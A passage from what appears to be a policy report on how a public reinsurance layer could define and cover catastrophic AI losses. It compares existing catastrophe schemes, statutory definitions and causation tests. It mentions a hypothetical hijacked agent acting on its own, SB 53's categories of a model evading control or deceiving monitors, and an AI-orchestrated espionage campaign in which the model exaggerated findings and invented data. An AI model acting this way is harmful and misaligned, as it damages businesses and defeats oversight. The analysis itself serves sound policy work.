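The first declaration followed the Lindt Café siege in Sydney, which began on December 15, 2014. A gunman held 18 people hostage, and two of them died. He claimed to act for Islamic State but also had a long history of personal grievances, and people disagreed about whether he was a terrorist. Treasurer Joe Hockey declared the siege a terrorist incident on January 15, 2015. The New South Wales coroner also concluded that it was terrorism, in May 2017. Businesses that lost trade while police closed the surrounding streets would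 have waited more than two years if their claims had depended on the coroner.

The next declaration took two days. After the shooting at Bondi Beach on December 14, 2025, the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), which runs the scheme, told insurers in its *Incident Notification* (2025) that the terrorism provisions would have no effect until the minister declared a terrorist incident. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, took advice from government agencies, consulted the home affairs minister and signed the declaration on December 16. Chalmers's *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance (Declared Terrorist Incident—Bondi Beach) Declaration 2025* (2025) identifies the attack by type, place and date, and the only reason it gives is that he was satisfied that the Act's conditions were met.

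Insurance Business' *Brokers face new questions over rarely tested exclusion clause* puts the insured cost of the Bondi attack at A$570,542 across 38 claims, too little for insurers to draw on the pool. It also reports a declaration for an attempted bombing in Perth on January 26, 2026, which injured nobody and damaged no property. ARPC expects no insured losses. Losses this small would fall below TRIA's $5 million floor.

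A declaration can still be useful when the pool pays nothing, because it overrides terrorism exclusions in private policies. The Australian Treasury's *Commonwealth overrules exclusion clauses for Bondi attack insurance claims* (2025) gave this as the purpose of the Bondi declaration. A café whose business policy excluded terrorism could therefore claim for an insured loss. By contrast, a British certificate would bring such an exclusion into force. Drafters of an AI scheme would have to choose whether certification overrides AI exclusions or brings them into force.

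ARPC has run a cyclone pool in Australia since July 2022, mainly for homes and small businesses. The Bureau of Meteorology tells ARPC when a cyclone begins and ends, and ARPC declares a cyclone event on that basis, so no minister has to judge whether a storm qualifies. The pool reinsures eligible wind and flood damage from the beginning of the cyclone until 48 hours after its end.

The Bureau already tracks cyclones for public safety, so it needs no special inquiry for insurance. But a fixed cutoff can leave part of a disaster's damage uncovered. Cyclone Jasper crossed the coast of north Queensland on December 13, 2023 and soon weakened. Its remnants stalled over land and caused severe floods around Cairns several days later. Much of that damage came after the 48 hours had run out, so insurers had to pay for it without the pool.

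### France's orders for natural disasters

France has recognized natural disasters by ministerial order since 1982. The law requires most property insurance to cover natural disasters, but insurers pay these claims only after the government publishes an order naming the municipalities, the dates and the type of disaster. Insurers can buy reinsurance from a state-owned company, CCR, with an unlimited government guarantee.

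The French Insurance Code limits the scheme to direct material damage whose decisive cause was a natural force of abnormal intensity. The usual precautions must also have failed to prevent the damage or been impossible to take. A badly built wall that falls in a normal winter storm would not qualify.

The mayor of an affected municipality sends a request to the prefect, the state's local representative. A commission of officials then studies technical reports, including data from the national weather service, and advises the ministers who sign the order. Since a 2021 reform, mayors have had 24 months to apply and the government two months to publish its decision.

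The Code does not put a number on "abnormal intensity", so officials use return periods, the average time expected between events of a given size. They generally treat a flood as abnormal if its return period is at least ten years. For drought, which cracks houses when clay soil shrinks, they used a threshold of 25 years until 2024, when they reduced it to ten. The change brought more damaged houses into the scheme, although the Code's definition stayed the same.

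Because the decision is made separately for each municipality, neighbors with the same damage can be treated differently. If a river reaches its ten-year level in one town but only its seven-year level in the next, a shopkeeper in the second town may have no claim under the scheme, even if her cellar flooded as badly as one in the first town.

A municipality or an affected property owner can challenge a refusal in the administrative courts. The government must give reasons, and applicants can obtain the technical reports behind the decision. Judges have upheld some refusals and annulled others. When they annul one, they commonly tell the ministers to reconsider the request, so an owner can win in court years after the damage and still have no order recognising the event. The courts offer applicants more protection than TRIA, which bars review, but they are much slower than the British tribunal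 is meant to be.

### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies involved give up several legal defenses, and victims no longer have to prove negligence. Insurers can pay claims without this finding. Congress added the category in 1966, and the Act bars courts from reviewing the Commission's decision.

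The category's main test was the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a reactor core to lose cooling water and partly melt, and radioactive gas escaped. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left the surrounding area. Insurers quickly opened a local office and paid families' living expenses without waiting for a finding of fault.

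The Commission's criteria, in part 140 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, have two stages. The Commission must first find a substantial release of radiation beyond the site, based on either the dose to people or the contamination of property. It must then find substantial damage, by any one of several measures. Doses are in rem, and a person in the United States received roughly 0.1 rem a year from natural sources at that time.

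| Stage | Measure | Level required | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Dose to a person offsite | Above 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 to the thyroid or other organs, or 60 to the skin | Below 0.1 rem to the whole body |
| Release | Contamination of 100 square meters offsite | For beta or gamma radiation, above 4 millirads an hour, or 40 on land next to the site that the operator owns or leases | Nothing close to these levels |
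| Damage | Deaths or hospital admissions offsite from radiation or other nuclear hazards | Five people within 30 days | None |
| Damage | Financial loss offsite | $2.5 million for one person, $5 million in total, or $5,000 for each of 50 people and $1 million in total | Not needed for the decision |

The Commission began its determination in July 1979, asked for public comments and appointed a staff panel to assemble the evidence. In April 1980, almost 13 months after the accident, it decided that no extraordinary nuclear occurrence had taken place. The highest estimated dose to anyone offsite was less than 0.5% of the whole-body limit. The accident therefore did not meet the requirement at the first stage, so the amount of damage could not change the result.

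The financial damage may well have been large enough. In 1981, the companies and their insurers agreed to a $25 million settlement, with $5 million for a public health fund and $20 million for economic losses, four times the Commission's $5 million limit. However, a settlement does not prove how much damage occurred, and only losses from nuclear hazards count toward the Commission's limits. People had spent money and lost business because they feared a larger release, and a test that required high radiation doses did not capture those losses.

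Despite the decision, the nuclear insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But people who sued over their health had to rely on ordinary state law, including its time limits, and could not use the special federal court procedure for extraordinary occurrences. In 1988, Congress extended federal jurisdiction to all nuclear incidents and applied the change to pending cases. More than 2,000 people eventually brought claims, and in 1996 a federal judge rejected the test cases for lack of evidence that radiation had caused the plaintiffs' illnesses.

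### Comparing the schemes on the test case

| Scheme | Decision-maker | Test | Speed | Review | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British terrorism | Treasury | Link to an organization that seeks to overthrow or influence a government by force | 21 days from Pool Re's notice | Tribunal decides the question itself | 13 events with £634 million paid, and a certificate in 2026 |
| Australian terrorism | Treasurer | Political, religious or ideological cause, with coercion or intimidation | A month for the Lindt Café, two days for Bondi | Ordinary judicial review | Declarations for the Lindt Café, Bondi and Perth |
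| Australian cyclones | Weather bureau, followed by ARPC | Existence of a cyclone | During the storm and shortly after | Ordinary judicial review | In regular use since 2022 |
| French natural disasters | Ministers | Natural force of abnormal intensity | Two months from the request | Administrative courts | In regular use since 1982 |
| US nuclear accidents | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Written limits for release and damage | Almost 13 months | None | Three Mile Island did not qualify |

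Under their current rules, none of these schemes could cover the $6.0 billion of insured losses in the test case. In Britain, Pool Re could cover losses only if the criminals who hijacked the AI agents had a connection to an organization that uses force against governments, and there is no evidence of one in the test case. Even with such a connection, it could cover only the eligible part of the $0.8 billion of physical damage and the lost income that followed directly from it. A British-style AI scheme would need to define the event differently and cover losses without physical damage. It could keep the 21-day certificate and the tribunal, as long as the tribunal could obtain the agents' logs.

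Under Australia's terrorism scheme, a minister could quickly declare an incident, but an AI catastrophe would lack the political, religious or ideological cause that the definition requires. The scheme's regulations also exclude losses from computer crime. To cover AI catastrophes, Australia would therefore need a wider definition and a narrower exclusion. It would also need some way to keep out small AI failures, because a declaration requires no minimum loss.

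Applying the cyclone model to AI would require a public body that monitors incidents as closely as the Bureau tracks storms, and a rule for when an incident ends. If the incident ended when the attackers lost access, at the end of day 3, a 48-hour extension would cover losses through day 5. That would include the first $3.5 billion and part of the $1.5 billion from days 4 to 7, but none of the $1.0 billion from days 8 and 9. If the incident ended when the harmful changes stopped, the pool could cover all $6.0 billion.

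French officials would have to say how abnormal the hijacking was without a long record of AI disasters from which to calculate a return period. Their order would also have to name the affected service rather than municipalities, because the victims were linked only by a software supplier. The rule on usual precautions would be easier to apply. Officials could check whether the deployer and its customers had taken normal security measures, although a strict version of the rule might deny cover to customers who had taken them if the deployer had not.

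The nuclear model would need an AI equivalent of the radiation dose, such as the number of businesses whose systems the agents changed without permission. The test case would easily exceed a $5 million damage limit, but a regulator could not reach a decision using the Commission's method without a release limit. The regulator would need to set that limit before the disaster and have access to the developer's and deployer's records to measure against it. If the regulator counted only systems that the agents had changed, businesses that shut down unaffected systems as a precaution could be left out, much like the families who fled Three Mile Island.

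## What makes a loss an AI loss?

Officials can recognize terrorism by its purpose and a flood by the height of a river, but an AI disaster has no equally obvious sign. It may involve a faulty model, a careless business, a criminal and ordinary software at once. A statute creating a public reinsurance layer must therefore define which disasters count as AI disasters. It can define them by the technology involved, the size or capability of the model, what the system did, or the kind of harm.

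### Four ways to draw the boundary

The sample clauses in this table are invented.

| Boundary | Sample clause | A case it wrongly includes | A case it wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Loss arising out of a machine-learning system" | A van hits a wall on a road that an AI route planner chose | An ordinary trading program floods a market with faulty orders |
| Size of model | "Loss involving a model trained with more than 10^26 operations" | A clerk uses a large model to write a letter, which sends one shipment to the wrong port | A small model opens the valves at thousands of water plants |
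| Conduct | "Loss from acts that an AI system took without human supervision" | A robot mower destroys a flower bed | Hundreds of engineers follow the same wrong advice from an AI system |
| Harm | "More than $1 billion of property damage" | A hurricane | AI agents stop card payments for a week and damage nothing |

A boundary based on technology is the easiest to write, but it can be very wide. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is a law on the safety of advanced models. It defines an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which covers even a spam filter. The same boundary leaves out ordinary programs that fail much as an AI agent might. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because old code in its order system sent the market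 millions of orders by mistake. Nobody had trained that code on data, so a machine-learning test would exclude the loss.

Training compute is easier to measure. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training by the developer. However, training compute is a poor guide to the damage a model can do in a particular job. The legislature itself found that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

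A capability test would track the danger more closely. The test might be, for example, whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help, as Trout and colleagues say Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could when the company unveiled it in April 2026. But someone would have to check each model for that ability, and an agent with permission to change customers' systems can ruin those systems without it.

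If a contract defines an AI loss by what the AI did, its coverage depends on which conduct the drafters choose. A clause limited to AI systems acting alone covers the loss when an agent deletes a company's files, but not when engineers follow an AI's bad advice. Extending the clause to advice would cover the engineers' loss, along with losses from every poor decision somebody made after asking a chatbot. A clause about malfunction could miss a hijacked agent, which may be doing exactly what its instructions say. Leung and colleagues observe that some AI insurance products seem to treat such attacks as failures of the model or agent, while cyber policies treat them as unauthorized access.

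Harm alone cannot show that a loss is an AI loss, so a test based on harm must be combined with another test. A limit to physical damage, like Pool Re's, would also exclude a shop that lost only sales.

### Definitions already in law

SB 53 combines size, conduct and harm. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The risk can come from the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases the model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

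- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from already public information, from lawful federal government activity, and from combinations of software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

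SB 53 uses a second term, "critical safety incident", for the events that developers must report. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
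- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only harm from a catastrophic risk has to be large to count. A stolen model or a loss of control counts if it injures even one person, and deception counts even if it harms nobody. The law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year identifies the large developers that have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but does not affect either definition.

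Two other states, New York and Illinois, have adopted the same wording and figures. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in amended form on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's law is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical.

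All three legislatures wanted developers to assess their models, disclose the risks and tell officials about incidents. If the definition is too wide, a developer files an unnecessary report, but the same mistake in a public reinsurance layer could cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

The word "foreseeable" would also work badly as a test for payment. It makes sense in a law about planning, because developers can plan only for risks they can foresee. In a public layer, it could exclude the surprises for which insurers most need help. Trout and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which agents alter a codebase or other environment that other agents rely on. If nobody could have foreseen the loop, its losses might not qualify.

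The exception for federal activity would cause a different problem. Suppose a federal agency lawfully uses an AI agent to manage air traffic, and the agent grounds cargo flights for a week. Insurers might owe shippers hundreds of millions of dollars, but the exception would rule out public reinsurance.

The definitions may also change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the meaning of "frontier model". If a public layer used whatever definitions were in SB 53, an amendment could change which disasters the layer covered while insurers were still bound by policies they had priced under the old wording.

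Even within SB 53, the boundary varies with the purpose. The whistleblower provisions replace "frontier model" with "foundation model", which has no minimum size. They also count a theft of model weights that damages only property. A wide definition does little harm there, since it mainly protects more employees.

The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower bar. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

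- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- "serious harm to property or the environment"

The definition sets no minimum number of victims, sum of money or model size. It is meant to alert regulators to dangerous products, and one death is reason enough to investigate a product. It can also apply when a property insurer would have little to pay, as when a recruitment system illegally rejects older applicants. A public layer could use the definition's opening words to establish that AI was involved, but it would need another rule to separate catastrophes from single accidents.

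### How insurers define AI when they exclude it

Insurers are writing their own definitions to exclude AI losses from policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Many are likely to use wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers. ISO has offered three optional AI exclusions since January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describe what these exclusions remove from coverage.

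| Form | Policy | Losses removed |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Each form excludes losses "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion but point out that it combines two very different risks. Some systems produce an answer and wait for the next request, while agents make plans and act on them over long periods. A public layer meant for disasters caused by agents would have to separate the two.

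The words "arising out of" broaden the exclusions further. Courts generally read this phrase to require only some causal connection, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). The insurance broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the CG 40 47 exclusion may apply even when AI was only one factor in a loss.

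The three forms change only liability insurance. A business that loses its own income when an AI system fails would normally claim under other policies. Jones Day (2026) gives the example of a failed logistics platform that disrupts a supply chain, a loss that cyber or property insurance may cover.

Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley has introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Leung and colleagues, lists 55 AI threats and records this clause as excluding 39 of them and the ISO forms as excluding only three. The difference is partly due to their method, which counts only the threats that the published ISO wording directly captures. Leung and colleagues expect the ISO forms to exclude more in practice.

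A few words can change the scope of an exclusion considerably. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a clause from an actual policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI "by the 'insured.'" If a thief uses AI to imitate a finance director's voice, the clause should not apply, because the thief is not the insured. It could apply if the phrase "by the 'insured'" were removed.

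Insurers' categories are also a poor guide to where losses occur. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their list of threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. A government that copied insurers' categories could end up reinsuring the cover that insurers find easiest to sell.

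### When the public and private definitions differ

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream foundation models. This is nearly the same category of losses that CSIS suggests a federal backstop should cover. If insurers followed the first recommendation and Congress followed the second, the government would promise to share claims that insurers no longer had to pay.

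Suppose a faulty update to one model makes a booking system cancel appointments at 400 clinics, and each clinic loses $2 million of income. If the clinics' policies exclude foundation-model failures, the insurers and the public layer pay nothing, and the clinics bear the whole $800 million. Requiring insurers to offer this cover, as TRIA does for terrorism, would help the clinics that bought it.

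Such a requirement helps only with losses that meet the public definition. If policies exclude everything involving AI but the statute covers only frontier models, a clinic whose booking system runs on a smaller model is covered by neither. Insurers can also be left uncovered. If an insurer's policies don't exclude AI but its own reinsurance contract does, and the model is too small to meet the public definition, the insurer would owe the $800 million without private or public reinsurance.

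If the public definition were wider than the private exclusions, the state would reinsure AI losses that insurers and their private reinsurers were willing to bear. If certification also overrode exclusions, as it does for terrorism in Australia, insurers would have to pay for losses they had not counted when setting premiums.

Insurers could avoid much of this by tying their exclusions to the statute. Many American policies exclude *certified* acts of terrorism, so the exclusion applies to the same events as the public program. An exclusion for certified AI events would work the same way, although a customer who had declined the separate cover would not know whether a claim was valid until officials decided whether to certify the event.

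### If AI writes most software

ISO's definition includes systems that create code, which raises an objection to any boundary based on AI's involvement. Once AI writes most software, almost any software failure could count as an AI loss. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike blamed a mismatch in a configuration file and gaps in its testing. If an AI system had written that file, the harm to airlines and hospitals would have been the same, but a scheme for losses "arising out of" AI could have covered it.

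The scheme could cover only what an AI system does while it is running, and treat the code it has written as ordinary software. That would exclude a CrowdStrike-style failure, even if an AI wrote the faulty file. But a popular model might put the same hidden flaw into the programs of thousands of companies. An attacker who found the flaw could cause the kind of correlated loss that public reinsurance is for, and the scheme would not cover it because no AI was running at the time.

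The statute could instead require a common source, so that an event qualifies only if many unrelated businesses suffer losses through the same model or agent. The hidden flaw would qualify, while a thousand unrelated bugs in AI-written programs would not. This test fits the reason for public cover, but a common source may be hard to prove. Trout and colleagues say it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's faulty configuration without technical logs. Tracing a line of code to the model that wrote it would require records that many programmers may not keep.

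A more radical reply is to drop the requirement that AI be involved and cover any sufficiently large digital failure. Officials would no longer need to ask who or what wrote the code. However, taxpayers would take on all catastrophic cyber risk, and it would be harder to justify charging AI developers for the scheme. Disputes over definitions would also continue, since insurers still do not agree on what a "cyber event" is, according to Trout and colleagues.

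The objection is strong against a clause that requires only AI involvement, but much weaker against one that requires a common source. For a scheme limited to AI, the common-source test seems the best of these replies, provided developers and deployers must keep the necessary logs.

### Applying the definitions to the test case

The table shows whether each definition would cover the losses from the hijacked software agent, based only on whether the event is an AI event. It does not apply the amounts in the state laws.

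| Definition | Days 1 to 3 ($3.5 billion) | Days 4 to 9 ($2.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss arising out of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Acts without human supervision | Doubtful, because attackers had access | Probably |
| AI malfunction | Doubtful, because the agent may have followed the attackers' instructions | Probably |
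| Physical damage involving AI | Only the physical part | Only the physical part |
| Many businesses harmed through the same agent | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk in the three state laws | Possibly, for a frontier model | Probably, for a frontier model |
| Serious incident in the EU AI Act | Yes, if the physical damage is serious | Yes, if the physical damage is serious |

The later losses fit the state laws more easily than the earlier ones. From day 4, the agent made harmful changes without the attackers, which looks like a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, although SB 53 does not define "cyberattack". For days 1 to 3, a court might treat the attackers as human supervisors, or it might decide that only someone entitled to control the agent can provide meaningful supervision. The question may not matter, because the definition requires only that the incident involve unsupervised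 conduct. If all nine days form a single incident, the agent's conduct on the later days could bring the full $6.0 billion in losses within the definition.

To qualify, the event must also have caused more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, because nobody died. The insured physical damage is only $0.8 billion, so the result may depend on whether lost income and the cost of restoring systems, which make up the other $5.2 billion of insured loss, count toward that threshold.

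Restoration costs probably count, at least in part. California and New York define property as "tangible or intangible property", and the Illinois General Assembly used the same definition in SB 315. Corrupted software and data fit that phrase. If repairing them cost more than $0.2 billion, less than 4 percent of the $5.2 billion, the total would pass $1 billion without any lost income. Uninsured damage could also count toward the total, because the definitions do not require the property to be insured. The standard American general liability policy, however, does not treat electronic data as tangible property, so an erased database could be property under SB 53 but not under the policy.

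It is much less clear that lost income counts. A shop that closes for a week and then recovers all its systems has lost sales but may not have lost any property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses sue in negligence for income they lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles, because they had suffered no injury to people or property. A court that applied the same distinction to SB 53 would exclude lost income.

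The best argument for including lost sales is that all three laws say a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. The legislatures would have had little need to say so if purely financial losses could never count. Courts must also interpret California's law liberally. But shares are intangible property, so the laws may exclude them without implying anything about sales. The narrower reading, which excludes lost sales, seems more likely. Different wording might not settle the question either. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, refers to $1 billion of "damages to rights in property", which could include being unable to use a computer but still does not mention income.

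A public layer can avoid this argument by counting insurance claims. TRIA's rules count amounts payable under eligible policies, so an insurer that owes a shop for lost sales does not have to show that the sales were property. An AI scheme with the same rule and a definition that covered all nine days would count the full $6.0 billion.

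## How much must AI have contributed when other causes were at work?

A definition can require that AI contributed to a disaster without specifying how much. Suppose an AI agent installs a faulty update at a hospital group, the backups fail because nobody maintained them, and a storm delays the engineers who could have restored the system. It is unclear whether a statute covering losses "caused by AI" would cover the resulting losses.

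### Tests that courts already use

Under the "but for" test, a loss counts only if it would not have happened without AI. The US Supreme Court applied this test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a criminal case about a man who died after taking heroin and several other drugs. The dealer faced a longer sentence under a statute that applies if death "results from" the drug. Experts said that the heroin had contributed, but they could not say that the man would have lived without it, and the Court held that a contribution was not enough. TRIA uses similar wording for losses "resulting from" terrorism. A court might read an insurance statute more generously than a criminal one, but if an AI statute copied the phrase, someone could still argue that a contribution from AI was not enough.

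The test can exclude too much when many small causes act together. Suppose ten companies each run 1,000 AI agents, the 10,000 agents together overload a payment network, and 9,000 would have been enough to do so. No single company's agents were necessary, so each company could argue that its own made no difference.

The UK Supreme Court dealt with this problem during the pandemic, in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Some business policies covered losses from disease within a set distance of the premises, typically 25 miles. Insurers argued that the government would have closed businesses whether or not anyone nearby was ill. The Court held that all the COVID-19 cases in the country by the date of a government measure were equally effective causes of it, although none was necessary or sufficient by itself. A policyholder therefore needed only one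 case within the radius. The Court also refused to weigh local cases against those elsewhere, calling that approach unworkable and unreasonable.

Insurance law normally looks for the proximate cause, meaning the most effective cause rather than the latest. The leading case is *Leyland Shipping v Norwich Union* (1918). A German submarine torpedoed a ship, which reached port, anchored in an exposed part of the harbor and sank three days later. The owners were insured against perils of the sea but not against the consequences of hostilities. The House of Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause, so the insurer did not have to pay.

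A long delay does not necessarily stop an event from counting as the cause of a loss. In 2021, builders in Exeter found a German bomb from 1942, and an army team's controlled detonation damaged university buildings. The university's policy excluded loss "occasioned by war". In *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023), the Court of Appeal ruled that the exclusion applied. It repeated the principle from *Arch* that human actions do not usually break the chain of causation unless wholly unreasonable or erratic. If a business shuts down its computers to stop a rogue AI agent, its lost sales could therefore still count as a result of the agent's conduct.

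A loss can also have two proximate causes of roughly equal effect. In *The Miss Jay Jay* (1987), a badly designed yacht failed in rough seas. The policy covered damage caused by the seas and did not mention the design, so the insurer had to pay. The result is usually different when the policy excludes one of the causes. In *Wayne Tank and Pump Company Ltd v Employers Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd* (1973), a factory burned down after a supplier installed an unsuitable pipe and somebody left the untested equipment running unattended overnight. The supplier's policy excluded damage caused by the goods it supplied. The English Court of Appeal held that the exclusion would prevail even if both causes mattered equally.

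Canada's Supreme Court declined to follow that rule in *Derksen* (2001). The court reasoned, according to a commentary on Mondaq, that insurers that want to exclude combined causes can write this into the policy. The same AI disaster could therefore qualify in Canada but not in England under identical wording. The wording of neighboring clauses can matter too. According to the law firm Stewarts, the university in the Exeter case argued that the English rule did not apply because other exclusions in its policy mentioned multiple causes and the war exclusion did not. It lost that argument at trial and did not pursue it on appeal.

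Many American policies contain such a clause. A typical one excludes a loss from flood, for example, even if another cause contributed "concurrently or in any sequence". In *Leonard v. Nationwide* (2007), which followed Hurricane Katrina, a federal appeals court upheld one under Mississippi law. The policy still covered damage from wind alone, but not damage that wind and water caused together. Courts in some other states, including California and Washington, will not apply such a clause if the dominant cause was covered.

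Liability law offers an easier test, material contribution. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker became ill from breathing dust from two machines, and his employer was at fault for the dust from only one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had contributed more than trivially to the illness. Under California's SB 53, a frontier model must likewise "materially contribute" to the harm, but the statute doesn't define the phrase, so a court would have to decide whether any contribution that is more than trivial is enough.

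The standard American AI exclusions use the phrase "arising out of", which is broader still but has limits. In *Worth Construction v. Admiral* (2008), a worker slipped on fireproofing that one contractor had applied to a staircase built by another. New York's highest court held that the injury did not arise out of the staircase builder's work, because the stairs were merely the place where the accident happened. By the same reasoning, a fire in a data center that runs AI models would not be an AI loss just because of where it started.

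### The espionage campaign of 2025

These tests are hardest to apply to cyberattacks in which people and AI work together. The best-documented early example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as which data to take. In one stage of the campaign, the AI worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

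Anthropic based its estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. The estimate measures AI's share of the work, which may be very different from its share of the loss. AI could do 90 percent of the work in an attack that would have succeeded anyway with older tools, or 5 percent in an attack that would have failed without the one weakness AI found.

A "but for" test would require a comparison with what the group could have done without AI. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the attack made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, a speed that human hackers could not have matched. But ordinary programs can also send requests faster than people can, so speed alone does not show that AI was necessary.

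Outside experts made similar points in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90 percent figure and said existing scripts and frameworks could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated, since state-backed groups had automated their work for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the individual attacks trivial but thought it was new and alarming that the AI coordinated them largely independently. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its work.

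These doubts are about 2025 models, and later models can do much more without help. As models improve, it should become easier to show that AI carried out an attack, but no easier to show what the attackers would have done without it.

Even on the sceptics' account, AI's contribution was more than trivial, so the campaign would pass the material contribution and "arising out of" tests whether AI's share was 90 percent or 50 percent. It might not pass the proximate cause test, because a court could treat Claude as the tool and the group's decision to spy as the effective cause. Anthropic was the main source of evidence about Claude's role, but it could see only what the attackers did with Claude. After an insured disaster, the company with the best evidence might also be a defendant.

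### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI can also contribute to an attack before anyone plans it. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif had found the first flaw in August with the help of an OpenAI model. Google's security company, Wiz, found the flaws independently weeks later, using models from OpenAI and Google. Calif said knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

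The flaws had existed for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers noticed bugs in 2024 but thought that nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed until Calif, with some help from AI, showed otherwise. Once attackers know the details of such flaws, they can exploit them with ordinary software, without AI.

Attackers made their first attempts on October 17, four days before the fixes came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker suggests that they had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Some later attackers may have used AI. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a break-in at a European government body that showed signs of AI agents. Sharing the fixes early with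 large web hosts helped prevent an initial wave of mass attacks, but attempts still ran into the millions. Insurers had received few claims by early November, although an executive at the cyber insurer Coalition expected more, as Hinton (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*.

Suppose a person with no AI tools reads about the flaws after the fixes come out and attacks a shop that has not installed them, causing a $1 million loss. Under a broad reading of "arising out of", this could be an AI loss because AI helped researchers find the flaws. Under a "but for" test, it depends on whether somebody would have found and published the flaws without AI. The losses from the October 17 attacks are harder to classify because nobody has established how those attackers learned of the flaws.

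Under a proximate-cause test, the attacker and the flaw would probably count as causes of the shop's loss, but the researchers' use of AI would not. The flaw's age would not rule it out. The law firm CMS describes an English appeal over train delays in which emergency speed restrictions were the immediate cause of the loss, but the court held that the worn rails that led to the restrictions were also a proximate cause. The researchers' use of AI is further from the shop's loss, and it also made the fixes possible.

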